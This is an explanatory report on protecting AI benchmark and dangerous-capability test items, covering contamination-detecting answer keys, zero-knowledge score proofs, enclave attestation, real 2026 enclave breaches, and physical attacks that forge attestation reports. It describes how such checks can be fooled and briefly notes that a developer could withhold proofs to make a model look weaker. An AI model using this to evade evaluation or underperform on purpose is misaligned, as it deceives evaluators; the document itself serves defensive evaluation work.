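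For example, a benchmark maker could replace "What is 17 + 25?" with "Add 17 and 25, then add either 1 or 2." Both 43 and 44 are correct, but the benchmark maker picks one at random and publishes only that one in the key. Even a model that adds perfectly will match the key on only about 50% of such questions if it hasn't learned the key, whichever answers it gives. A model that scores much higher has probably learned the key.

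How far above 50% a model must score to justify a firm accusation of cheating depends on the number of questions. On a test with 400 questions, a perfect honest model would match 200 answers on average and would reach 240, or 60%, only about once in 25,000 attempts. With 100 questions, it would reach 60% about once in 35 attempts, which is too often to support a firm accusation.

Ishida and colleagues report that the method detected contamination accurately on a wide range of benchmarks, models and training methods. *CapBencher* claims that the method also detects other kinds of overfitting, such as choosing a model because it happens to do well on the test, and reports that the changed benchmarks rank models in the same order as the originals.

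The alarm can miss a substantial leak in a weaker model. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions, so that its honest score is 20%. If it memorises the published answers to a quarter of the test, it gets all of those right and 20% of the remainder:

25% + (75% × 20%) = 40%.

Its score has doubled but is still below the 50% cap. A developer that cheats deliberately knows the cap and can also stay below it.

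The method only partly hides the original answers. A reader who sees 44 in the key knows that the sum is either 42 or 43. That does little harm in arithmetic, but in a test on weapons it would leave an attacker with two possibilities. CapBencher can therefore keep scores on a public benchmark trustworthy, but it protects hazardous answers poorly.

### Proving an answer without showing it

*P⁴Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues and also presented at ICML, uses zero-knowledge proofs to make reported scores easier to check. The benchmark maker publishes the problems. A developer runs its model on them and, for each correct answer, submits a proof that the answer is right. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer, so the answers stay out of future training data and nobody has to trust a central organiser to mark them.

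The researchers built the system for two types of mathematical problem. In Boolean satisfiability, the model has to find values for a set of true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition in a list. In the discrete logarithm problem, it has to find a hidden exponent, such as the power to which 3 must be raised to leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The answer is 5, the secret key in the earlier blind lookup example. Zhao and colleagues report that in experiments with frontier language models, the system effectively distinguished the models' capabilities, and that generating and checking the proofs remained practical.

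A simple calculation can confirm an answer to either type of problem. No such calculation exists for a question about laboratory technique, so the benchmark maker would again have to supply a hidden answer for the proof to refer to.

The proof also doesn't show where the answer came from, so a developer could solve the problems with conventional software and credit its language model. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the model's own computation, which is much harder for large models. A developer could also withhold proofs to make its model look weaker, which may be the more serious form of misreporting in tests of dangerous capabilities.

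### Use on frontier models

No developer or evaluator appears to have published a frontier model's score on a hashmark. Straumli AI, Bricman's company, wrote in *Towards AI safety infrastructure talk and outline* that it was already using the method, but named no model and gave no results. The published trials on leading models, including those by Zhao and colleagues and the First Proof organisers, used zero-knowledge proofs or encrypted answers instead.

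Biosecurity testing still relies on private questions. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the API's filters on biological content switched off. It used questions about expert knowledge and tasks for AI agents, and hashes could not have been used to mark most of the agent tasks. SecureBio says in its published principles that it keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks, since a large gap could mean that a model has already been exposed to some of the test.

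## Checking an enclave before sending it secrets

An evaluator can keep its questions private while running them on a rented machine, provided the machine is an enclave running the agreed software. The evaluator usually connects over a network and may have no other way to inspect the machine. A dishonest host could use an ordinary server instead, or an enclave whose software copies everything it receives. The evaluator and the model owner therefore both check the enclave's attestation, a signed report of the software it is running, before they send anything.

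### How the processor produces its report

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the Gemini pilot, explains that the evidence starts when the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the private key, so anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

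The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

In most cloud services the enclave holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The software starts in layers, in this order: the firmware, which prepares the virtual machine; the core of the operating system (the kernel); the programs that load the application; and the application. The machine hashes each layer before running it and combines the hashes into a value called the measurement.

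As a small example, suppose the measurement starts at 0. To add a layer, the machine multiplies the current value by 7, adds the new layer's hash, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

| Layer | Hash | Calculation | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 30 | 12 × 7 + 30 = 114 | 13 |
| Application | 45 | 13 × 7 + 45 = 136 | 35 |

If the host alters the kernel so that its hash becomes 31, the final value is 42, and an evaluator who expects 35 will notice. The altered kernel cannot undo this, because the machine hashed it before running it and software can only add to the measurement. With numbers this small, the host could swap the application for one whose hash is 38, which would bring the final value back to 35. Real measurements have 384 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find such a replacement.

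Intel TDX keeps one measurement of the enclave's initial contents and four more that the software adds to as it starts. AMD SEV-SNP measures only the initial contents, so a common solution is to put the expected hashes of the next layers into the firmware, which then starts only layers that match.

The report contains the measurement, the version numbers of the processor's security firmware, and settings such as whether debugging is allowed. It also has a 64-byte field that the software in the enclave can fill. On AMD chips, a separate security processor signs the report, while Intel supplies a small enclave to sign it.

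All of this depends on the chip's secrets staying secure. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that also allows forgery.

### Adding the graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the evaluator needs evidence about those too. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have their own signing keys and certificates and can sign a report of their firmware and configuration.

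A GPU report alone does not show which computer the GPU is connected to. A host could present a genuine report from a processor in one building and a genuine report from a GPU in another, then send the test items to an unprotected GPU. To prevent this, software in the processor's enclave has to check the GPU itself:

1. The software opens an encrypted connection to the GPU and sends it a new random number.
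2. The GPU returns a signed report that includes this number.
3. The software checks the signature, the certificate and the GPU's measurements.
4. If they are correct, it sends data to the GPU only through that encrypted connection.

The processor's measurement covers the software that carries out these steps. An evaluator who has checked that software and confirmed that the measurement matches it therefore has good reason to trust the GPU as well. But the processor's report will be valid even if the software skips a step.

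The evaluator can check both reports itself or leave this to an outside service that holds the keys to the data. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes such a service, using what NVIDIA calls composite attestation. A program inside the enclave gathers the evidence and sends it to the key service. The reports still have to come from the same connected machine, so the service also depends on trustworthy software inside the enclave.

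### Turning a measurement into knowledge of the software

An evaluator that sees the same measurement every day knows that the software has not changed, but not what the software does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and show that it produces the program with that measurement.

This is ordinarily difficult because building the same source code twice gives slightly different files. The tools that turn source code into a program may record the date, a folder name or the order they read the files in, and any such difference changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these differences, for example by fixing the version of every tool, setting all dates to the same value and sorting the files. Anyone who builds the software then gets an identical file and can compute the same measurement.

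Trask and colleagues point out that evaluators can ask an auditor or another participant to rebuild the software instead of doing it themselves, since every honest person who rebuilds it gets the same result. If the host has substituted different software, one person publishing a mismatch is enough to reveal it.

The rebuild should cover as much as possible of the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the secrets to stay secret. This includes the operating system and the programs that start the application. Nobody outside AMD and Intel can rebuild the firmware those companies write for their own chips, because it is closed-source.

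Trask and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this. The evaluator already trusts the manufacturer to vouch for the signing key, and the firmware is the same for every customer, so the host can't prepare a special version for one victim. These are good reasons not to fear a dishonest host, but they don't rule out a mistake in the firmware, which would affect every customer at once.

Even the software above this level is often hard to rebuild. In the Gemini pilot, outsiders could not reproduce Google's individual operating-system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

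### The check, and where WhatsApp's went wrong

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them. Features such as AI summaries need readable text, so Meta built a system that processes the messages in enclaves with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which Trail of Bits published in April 2026, reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Some would have let a compromised system pass the check.

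The list below sets out the check for an evaluator with test items to protect, along with the problems Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp:

1. Compute the expected measurement from the source code, or get it from someone trustworthy who has done so. Meta had made progress towards letting outside researchers rebuild WhatsApp's enclave software, but Trail of Bits found that full reproducibility was still difficult.

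2. Find out what the enclave loads that the measurement does not cover. WhatsApp's system loaded files of settings after it had taken the measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have used one of these settings to load malicious code that copied every message, and the report would still have looked valid. Meta now limits which characters the settings can contain and rejects known dangerous ones.

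The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe a virtual machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious host could have listed fake devices in these tables to gain access to messages or encryption keys in the protected memory. Meta wrote a new start-up program that checks the tables' signatures, and any tampering now changes the measurement. This is a stronger fix than filtering the settings, because a filter may miss a dangerous setting its designers did not think of.

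3. Send the enclave a new random number, called a nonce, and check that the signed report contains it. WhatsApp's reports originally contained neither a number from the user's app nor a timestamp. Someone who broke into one enclave could have kept its report and connection keys, then used them on a fake server for as long as they liked. Meta now includes the random number that the app sends whenever it opens an encrypted connection. For new designs, Trail of Bits recommends tying the report to a value derived from the whole opening exchange.

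4. Check the signature and follow the certificates back to the manufacturer. The evaluator should also make sure that debugging is off, since debugging can let the host read the enclave's memory. A genuine signature does not show who has physical control of the chip, and Trail of Bits warns that SEV-SNP does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Meta therefore added controls on which processors WhatsApp trusts and published the identities of authorised machines in external logs.

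5. Check that the processor has the latest security patches. WhatsApp read the patch level from the report, but an attacker who controlled outdated firmware could have entered a false number there. The manufacturer's certificate is more reliable. On AMD chips the signing key depends on the firmware version, so old firmware cannot use the key and certificate of a newer version. Meta now reads the patch level from the certificate and rejects anything below a minimum set in the app's code.

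6. Compare the reported measurements with the expected ones, for both the processor and the GPU. Any unexplained difference is a reason to stop. An evaluator that accepts "almost the same" software no longer knows what will handle its test items.

7. Check that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. When the enclave starts, it creates a new pair of keys and puts the public key, or a hash of it, into the report. The evaluator uses this key to set up the connection. Without this check, a host could pass on a genuine report but supply its own encryption key, then read everything the evaluator sends.

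8. Release the data only if all the checks succeed. The data may already be on the host's disk in encrypted form, in which case the owner releases only the key. The evaluator and the model owner should each control the keys to their own data, because a host in charge of the key service could release them to other software.

Both sides have to check the enclave independently. If the evaluator relies on the model owner's word that the enclave is sound, it is trusting the party it wants to hide the questions from. Both sides also have to check again if the enclave restarts, since it may load different software and will create new keys.

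Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It left the other eight unfixed, all low severity or informational, and gave its reasons in the audit report. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, and that other companies were likely to repeat them. It wrote that Meta could have caught many of them by testing what happens when components don't behave as expected or someone supplies malicious input.

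An evaluator can do some of this testing without a security team. It can give its checking software an old report, a report with the wrong measurement, and a report from a processor with outdated firmware. If the software accepts any of them, the evaluator should fix it before sending real test items.

### What a valid report does not prove

An enclave can have a valid report and still be easy to break into. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins. An administrator could wait until a user had checked the report, then log in and change the software. The enclave's operating system therefore needs remote login switched off. The application must also be unable to send data to arbitrary destinations.

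Incidents in 2026 at Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that offer AI services in enclaves, showed other ways to lose data. In each case the weakness was in software or in how the company ran its systems, and neither company reported a break in the hardware's encryption.

#### Phala, June 2026

Phala rents out virtual machines in enclaves. On 31 May and 1 June an attacker changed about 100 of its customers' machines and gained access to their secrets. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) traces this to the online interface customers use to manage their machines. Some parts of the interface did not check whether the person making a change owned the machine.

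The attacker used this flaw to replace a script that runs before the customer's application starts. The script has access to the customer's decrypted secrets, because some customers need them at that stage. Saving the new version also restarted the machine, so the attacker's script ran immediately and sent the secrets to an outside server. The secrets included passwords and access keys for other services, so the damage could spread beyond Phala.

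Phala found that the enclave hardware and the attestation process were intact, but that was little help to the affected customers. An evaluator that had checked its enclave in May and relied on that result would have had no warning of the change. Checking again after the restart could have revealed the change if the measurement covered the start-up script. But the machines decrypted the secrets without waiting for their owners to approve the new script, so even a careful customer might have noticed too late.

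This is a strong reason for data owners to control the release of their own keys. If the key service accepts only a measurement the owner has approved, and that measurement covers the start-up script, the enclave can't decrypt the data after an unauthorised change. The flaw did not affect machines that used Phala's other key service, which relies on a blockchain.

An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty code. The code called a function that finds a machine by its identifier without checking the owner, although a safer function was available. Both functions worked normally when customers changed their own machines, so Phala's tests didn't reveal the difference and its human reviewers didn't notice it.

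A customer reported something odd more than 16 hours after the first confirmed change to a customer's machine, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour later. The company had a full record of every change but was not monitoring it in real time. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) advised affected customers to replace both their machines and their secrets. Restoring the old script could stop further theft, but the thief would still have the passwords already stolen.

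Phala has since added automatic tests that reject code without an ownership check. It also plans to send alerts when someone tries to change another customer's machine and, in the longer term, to limit where machines can send data. A double-blind evaluation should have such a limit from the start, because the enclave needs to communicate with only a few known parties.

#### Phala, November 2026

According to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language news report *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, the security company Dragos discovered the second incident by sending two million test prompts through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many AI providers. Each prompt contained a unique tracking link, a decoy password or a decoy access key. Someone later tried to use the decoys, which showed that data had leaked.

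OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the company removed three providers and stopped listing 125 model connections as "zero data retention", the label for services that promise not to keep users' data. Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Outside accounts agree that Phala was one but disagree about the other two.

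According to ENTER.CO's summary of Phala's explanation, an attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, may have had access until 8 November, and obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) links to Phala's detailed incident report and gives the cause: the server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker had first broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave's protection.

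Andrew Miller, who has reviewed such systems as a volunteer, argues that an enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. This is plausible, since a bypass mode is meant to skip the normal protections. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic passing through software in development mode.

The customer therefore has to check the report for the particular machine that will receive the data, rather than rely on a company's statement that it uses enclaves. This is harder through a reseller or a service such as OpenRouter, which may not pass the report on. An evaluator with hazardous questions should connect to the enclave directly.

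One of the three companies removed in the incident used enclaves. That looks like a high proportion, since providers using enclaves handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Miller. But three companies are too few to show whether enclaves make leaks more likely.

#### NEAR AI, November 2026

NEAR AI's enclaves ran the software the company had published, but that software had a flaw. NEAR AI (2026) reported that an attacker used a vulnerability in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, to execute code on one of its servers. On 8 November the attacker could have observed the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

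The attacker also got from this server into other parts of the company's systems. NEAR AI listed the following losses:

- account details of about 100 users, including names and email addresses
- the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents, which were on an older system outside the enclaves
- the access keys of two cloud customers, which had appeared in logs.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored private conversations or uploaded files. It said that someone could have read the confidential requests, but did not say that anyone had.

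Miller attributes the attack to two mistakes. NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, so only the company's own proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, separated them from the internet. The proxy had a flaw that let an outside request reach those functions. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November.

Attestation could not have prevented the NEAR AI breach, because the attestation report correctly identified the software that was running, and that software had the flaw. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". NVIDIA gives a similar warning about its own system and adds that a host can still shut an enclave down or refuse to run it.

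NEAR AI patched SGLang on all its servers, replaced the affected credentials and took its private chat feature offline. It also said it would examine the software in and around its enclaves as strictly as the enclaves themselves.

An enclave for a single evaluation should be easier to protect than a public AI service. It does not have to accept requests from the public, and the parties can leave out administrative functions the test does not need and shut the enclave down afterward. But if they run the model with a general-purpose program such as SGLang, they still have to know which functions it offers and who can access them.

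### Volunteer audits

Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for such problems. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these AI services share, a 2025 review by zkSecurity of dstack, which both Phala and NEAR AI build on. He also knows of no such provider that offers rewards for finding flaws in its enclave services. Most of the checking therefore falls to volunteers.

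They start with the attestation report and the published code, and look for anything the host could change without changing the report, such as a setting, a start-up script or an encryption key that arrives from outside. They also look for ways data could leave the enclave.

Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing the attack on NEAR AI. It had reviewed every version of the enclave software since July. In August it pointed out that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September it pointed out that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them. According to Miller, it missed that one of these functions could run code and that the proxy had a flaw. Each finding alone might have looked minor.

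Volunteers also found an encryption mistake at Venice, a company that resells access to AI models. Venice's service encrypts a user's prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave then encrypts its answer with a key from the user, but this key travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. A dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could have substituted another key and read the answers.

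A researcher known as KTibow reported the problem in November 2026. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing it. The enclave's report could still be valid, because the weakness was in how the user's key reached the enclave. Evaluators should therefore make sure that the enclave can verify their key too, especially if the answers would reveal what the questions were about.

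These examples are good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws when they can see the code. They also show that several people can read the same code and miss the same mistake. Volunteers choose what to examine and when, and none has to finish before a test begins. An evaluator with hazardous items should pay specialists to review the exact version it plans to use, then refuse any later version they have not checked.

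The evaluator should also keep a copy of the attestation, the certificates and the source code with the test results. Miller describes public logs that preserve this information for AI services, so that auditors can check later what was running on a given day. If someone discovers a flaw a year after the test, the evaluator can work out whether its enclave had that flaw and whether to stop using the questions.

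## Deciding whose hardware to trust

An attestation report is good evidence only if the chip maker is honest and competent and nobody with physical access to the machine attacks it. The chip maker must be trusted because it designs the protection and certifies the keys that sign the reports. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat enclaves from both Intel and AMD. The evaluator and the model owner therefore need to know who has physical access to the machine, as well as what software it runs.

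### What a stolen signing key allows

Suppose an evaluator expects the measurement 35, and a thief has copied the signing key from a genuine processor. The thief uses an ordinary computer with no enclave to write a report containing the measurement 35, the evaluator's random number, and an encryption key that the thief controls. The thief signs the report with the stolen key, so the certificates lead back to the manufacturer. The report passes all the usual checks, and the evaluator sends its test items to a computer whose owner can read them.

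Unless the evaluator also checks which chip produced the signature, a thief can use a key from any genuine chip of the right type, such as one in a second-hand server that the thief bought and attacked at home. The thief still has to get the evaluator to connect to the wrong computer, which is easy for a dishonest host and harder for an outsider.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

A server's memory modules sit outside the processor, so an enclave's data has to be encrypted before it travels to them. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020) that someone who watched the connection between processor and memory could see which parts of memory an enclave was using. Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment in earlier work in *TEE.fail* (2026). They built their own from second-hand parts for less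 than $1,000.

The attacks of autumn 2025 all tapped or tampered with this connection. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The WireTap researchers later extended their work in TEE.fail. The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

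| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Limited access to the motherboard | Physical access, under 45 minutes | Physical access and control of the operating system, about 15 minutes |
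| What the researchers obtained | The ability to read and change SGX-protected memory | An Intel attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |

Battering RAM followed an even cheaper attack. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes how about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module were enough to break SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel and AMD responded with firmware defences. *Past the Perimeter* (TU Graz, 2026), the summary of a talk on both attacks, reports that Battering RAM defeated those defences.

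TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with every security update installed and used them to sign a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements. Intel's checking software gave the report its highest rating, "UpToDate". WireTap joined the test network of the Secret Network blockchain and received a secret that the network's members share.

Chuang and colleagues defeated the protection of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs without breaking the chips, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Software in the processor's enclave should notice such a swap, but an attacker who forges the processor's report can make it appear that this software is running when it isn't. The researchers ran a programming tool and a chatbot interface without enclave protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. An evaluator using that chatbot would have exposed their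 questions to the machine's operator.

Battering RAM and WireTap targeted CPUs, but Battering RAM can also endanger GPU work, because an attacker who controls the SEV-SNP machine managing a GPU can access data before it reaches the GPU. WireTap was demonstrated on SGX, which does not protect the virtual machines that usually control confidential GPUs.

### Why deterministic encryption matters

Current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value until the key changes. Suppose grading software in an enclave keeps writing its latest verdict to one address, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 1 always becomes 83 and 0 always becomes 27, someone watching the memory might see 83, 83, 27, 83. Even without the encryption key, the watcher can tell that the third verdict differs from the others. If the watcher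 also knows that the model got the first question right, they can work out all four verdicts.

Randomised encryption might turn the same verdicts into 83, 12, 60 and 41, which reveal nothing. Because the encryption was not randomised, Chuang and colleagues could match encrypted values to known data and recover an Intel attestation key from a single signature. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) names deterministic encryption as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

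Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption every time they wrote to memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Varying the encryption takes extra storage and time. For example, an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would add 125 gigabytes to each terabyte, and the processor would have to read and update the counters.

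### The makers' reply

Neither company plans to fix this on existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because AMD did not design SEV-SNP to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel has also indicated that no update to a processor's internal code could change how the processor encrypts memory.

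In response to the DDR4 attacks, Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of this encryption. It recommends a memory-integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data, but it would not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in TEE.fail.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader of his blog replied that enclaves mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that full physical protection would need tamper-resistant hardware like that in hardware security modules, which are sealed devices for storing keys.

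Intel and AMD published the limits years before these attacks. But Schneier is right that customers buy enclaves to keep the machine's operator out, and the operator can open the case. Customers should assume that the promise that a host can't read their data covers only the host's software.

Another comment on the blog quotes a stopgap from the TEE.fail researchers, in which a program places a changing 64-bit number alongside every 64 bits of secret data before the processor encrypts it. This stops encrypted values from repeating but doubles the memory the data takes up, which matters little for a short key but a lot for a large model's weights. Customers also can't add the stopgap to Intel's signing software, so it would not prevent forged reports.

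### Attacks by software alone

Some attacks need only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used one to steal the master secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and firmware, which a cloud operator has.

Someone with the master secret can work out the signing key for every firmware version and forge a report for any of them. Once the secret is out, reading the patch level from the manufacturer's certificate, as WhatsApp now does, no longer helps. A firmware update would not help either, because the secret is a permanent part of the chip. AMD published a notice about part of the attack in May 2026. Evaluators should check the processor type in the attestation and refuse Milan processors.

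Updates still protect against other attacks. Shen and Qin list two recent attacks on SEV-SNP, Fabricked and StackWarp. In Fabricked, the host interferes while the machine starts up. StackWarp can take over or corrupt a program in the enclave. AMD has released fixes, so it is still worth enforcing a minimum patch level on newer chips.

No server chip on sale appears to prevent physical attacks on memory. AMD's Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but TEE.fail got around this by reading the memory connection directly. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Chips from other designers have related weaknesses. In August 2026, *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues) presented a memory attack on TrustZone, the protected area in many ARM processors.

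Enclaves can also leak data through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and another program can sometimes tell which data the enclave used by timing its own memory accesses. TDXploit, a 2025 attack by Fabian Rauscher and colleagues that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites, introduced new ways to pause a TDX enclave after each instruction and observe its use of the cache.

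Watching the cache would reveal little about a question while the language model processes it, because most of the model's arithmetic follows the same path whatever the question. But the software that splits the question into tokens looks up pieces of text in a table, and its path depends on the question. Renting a whole machine keeps other customers away from the cache, though the host can still run its own software on that machine.

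### Choosing the host

If one of the two parties hosts the test, it has both a reason to attack the enclave and the access to do it. When the model owner is the host, the enclave protects the questions from the owner's ordinary staff and software, but not from a team the owner sends to open the server. When the evaluator is the host, the weights are exposed to the same risk, which is harder to accept because a leak of the weights is permanent.

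| Host | Who could attack the machine physically | Secrets most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner's site | The owner's staff | Test items |
| The evaluator's site | The evaluator's staff | Weights |
| A neutral cloud | Cloud staff, or anyone who bribes or compels them | Both |
| A jointly guarded machine | Both sides' guards together, or one side's if the other's are careless | Both |

A neutral cloud provider has little stake in the score, so an attack would probably need a dishonest employee, a legal order or a secret deal with one of the parties. To be neutral, the provider must be independent of both parties, which it was not in the 2026 Gemini pilot.

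The largest cloud providers guard their data centres well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes six layers of access control at Google's, including armed guards and biometric checks. An attacker would have to bring equipment past them, fit it to a running server and take the data out without being seen by anyone who might report it. An insider with the right privileges could attract less notice by changing firmware or supplying false hardware tables. Customers using Google's ordinary confidential machines have no signed reference values to check those tables against.

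The same review warns that a government could force a cloud provider to help with an attack in secret. It also speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root keys, which a government could demand. In 2023, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that the recipient may not tell its customers about. A demand for records probably could not force a company to tamper with a server, although other legal powers may go further. An evaluator that fears a particular government should choose a host outside that government's reach and check where its network traffic goes.

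The parties could guard the server jointly by keeping it in a locked room that neither can open alone, with staff from both sides present whenever anyone works on it. They have to guard it continuously, since the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. They also have to know where the server came from, because an earlier owner could have copied its keys. As a precaution, they could buy several new servers and choose one at random just before the test. This arrangement is realistic for a single server or a rack, but much harder for a model that runs only in its developer's data centre.

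If the model owner insists on hosting the test, the evaluator can ask that both parties guard the hardware. Without that protection, the evaluator should assume that a determined owner could read the test questions, and use only questions it can accept being leaked.

### Proving where a machine stands

Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can download Google's published firmware and run it at home, and the resulting TDX report looks the same as one from a Google data centre. After the 2025 attacks, every enclave-based blockchain network that published a response either already controlled who could run its machines or added such controls.

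TEE Anchor, the system Sakurai proposes, uses the identity number built into each processor:

1. The organisation that runs the data centre reads the number from data that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues a certificate stating that a processor with this number belongs to it.
3. The evaluator checks the attestation as usual, then compares the processor's number with the one in the certificate.

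Suppose the data centre's processor has the number 9023 and a thief's processor at home has 4471. The thief can forge any measurement, but the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to 4471, which doesn't match 9023. In Sakurai's prototype, the additional check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can cancel a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

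Several other methods offer similar evidence:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a separate security module called a TPM | Adds another component to trust, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
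| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members who inspect the machine in person | Slow, and hard to extend to many machines |

According to the 2026 review, Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, but Google did not do so for its ordinary confidential machines. Google's Confidential Space service, which runs customers' programs in a more restricted form, does provide a token signed by Google. The review describes Intel's endorsement tools as unfinished, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was supplying the tools alongside its attestation software.

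With all of these methods, the customer must still trust whoever vouches for the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the model owner hosts the test, the owner's certificate proves only that the server is in a place where the owner can open it. Proof of location is therefore most useful with a neutral cloud or a jointly guarded machine, where it stops an outsider from substituting another computer.

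### Revocation, seals and split secrets

Revoking a stolen key makes the evaluator's software reject future reports signed with it. But someone has to discover the theft first, and the keys from TEE.fail came from machines that looked fully up to date. On Intel servers, a factory reset also gives the machine a new identity, so reports forged under the old identity no longer match the owner's current certificate. Neither measure recovers questions the evaluator has already sent to a fake enclave.

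Numbered seals and cameras can help reveal an intrusion. The parties can photograph the seals before the test and inspect them afterwards. If a seal is broken, the evaluator can retire its questions, but the model owner can do little once someone has copied the weights. Soldering the memory in place would make tampering slower, although a reader of Schneier's blog noted that a distant customer has no reasonable way to confirm that this has been done. De Meulemeester and Wilke suggest building memory into the processor package, which would limit the amount of memory.

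Another approach is to split a secret between enclaves from different makers. An evaluator could divide the key to its stored questions between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that a thief needs both shares. If each machine had a 2% chance of a break-in and the risks were independent, the chance of a break-in at both would be 0.04%. The risks are not fully independent, because TEE.fail works against both makers' chips. The machines should therefore at least be in different buildings under different operators.

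This protects the key in storage, but to run the test, one enclave normally has to hold the whole question and the model's weights in usable form. Multi-party computation would avoid this but is far too slow for large models. Running complete copies of a test on several hosts can help expose a host that alters the results, but gives thieves more places to attack. With five hosts and a 2% risk at each, the chance of at least one break-in is 9.6%.

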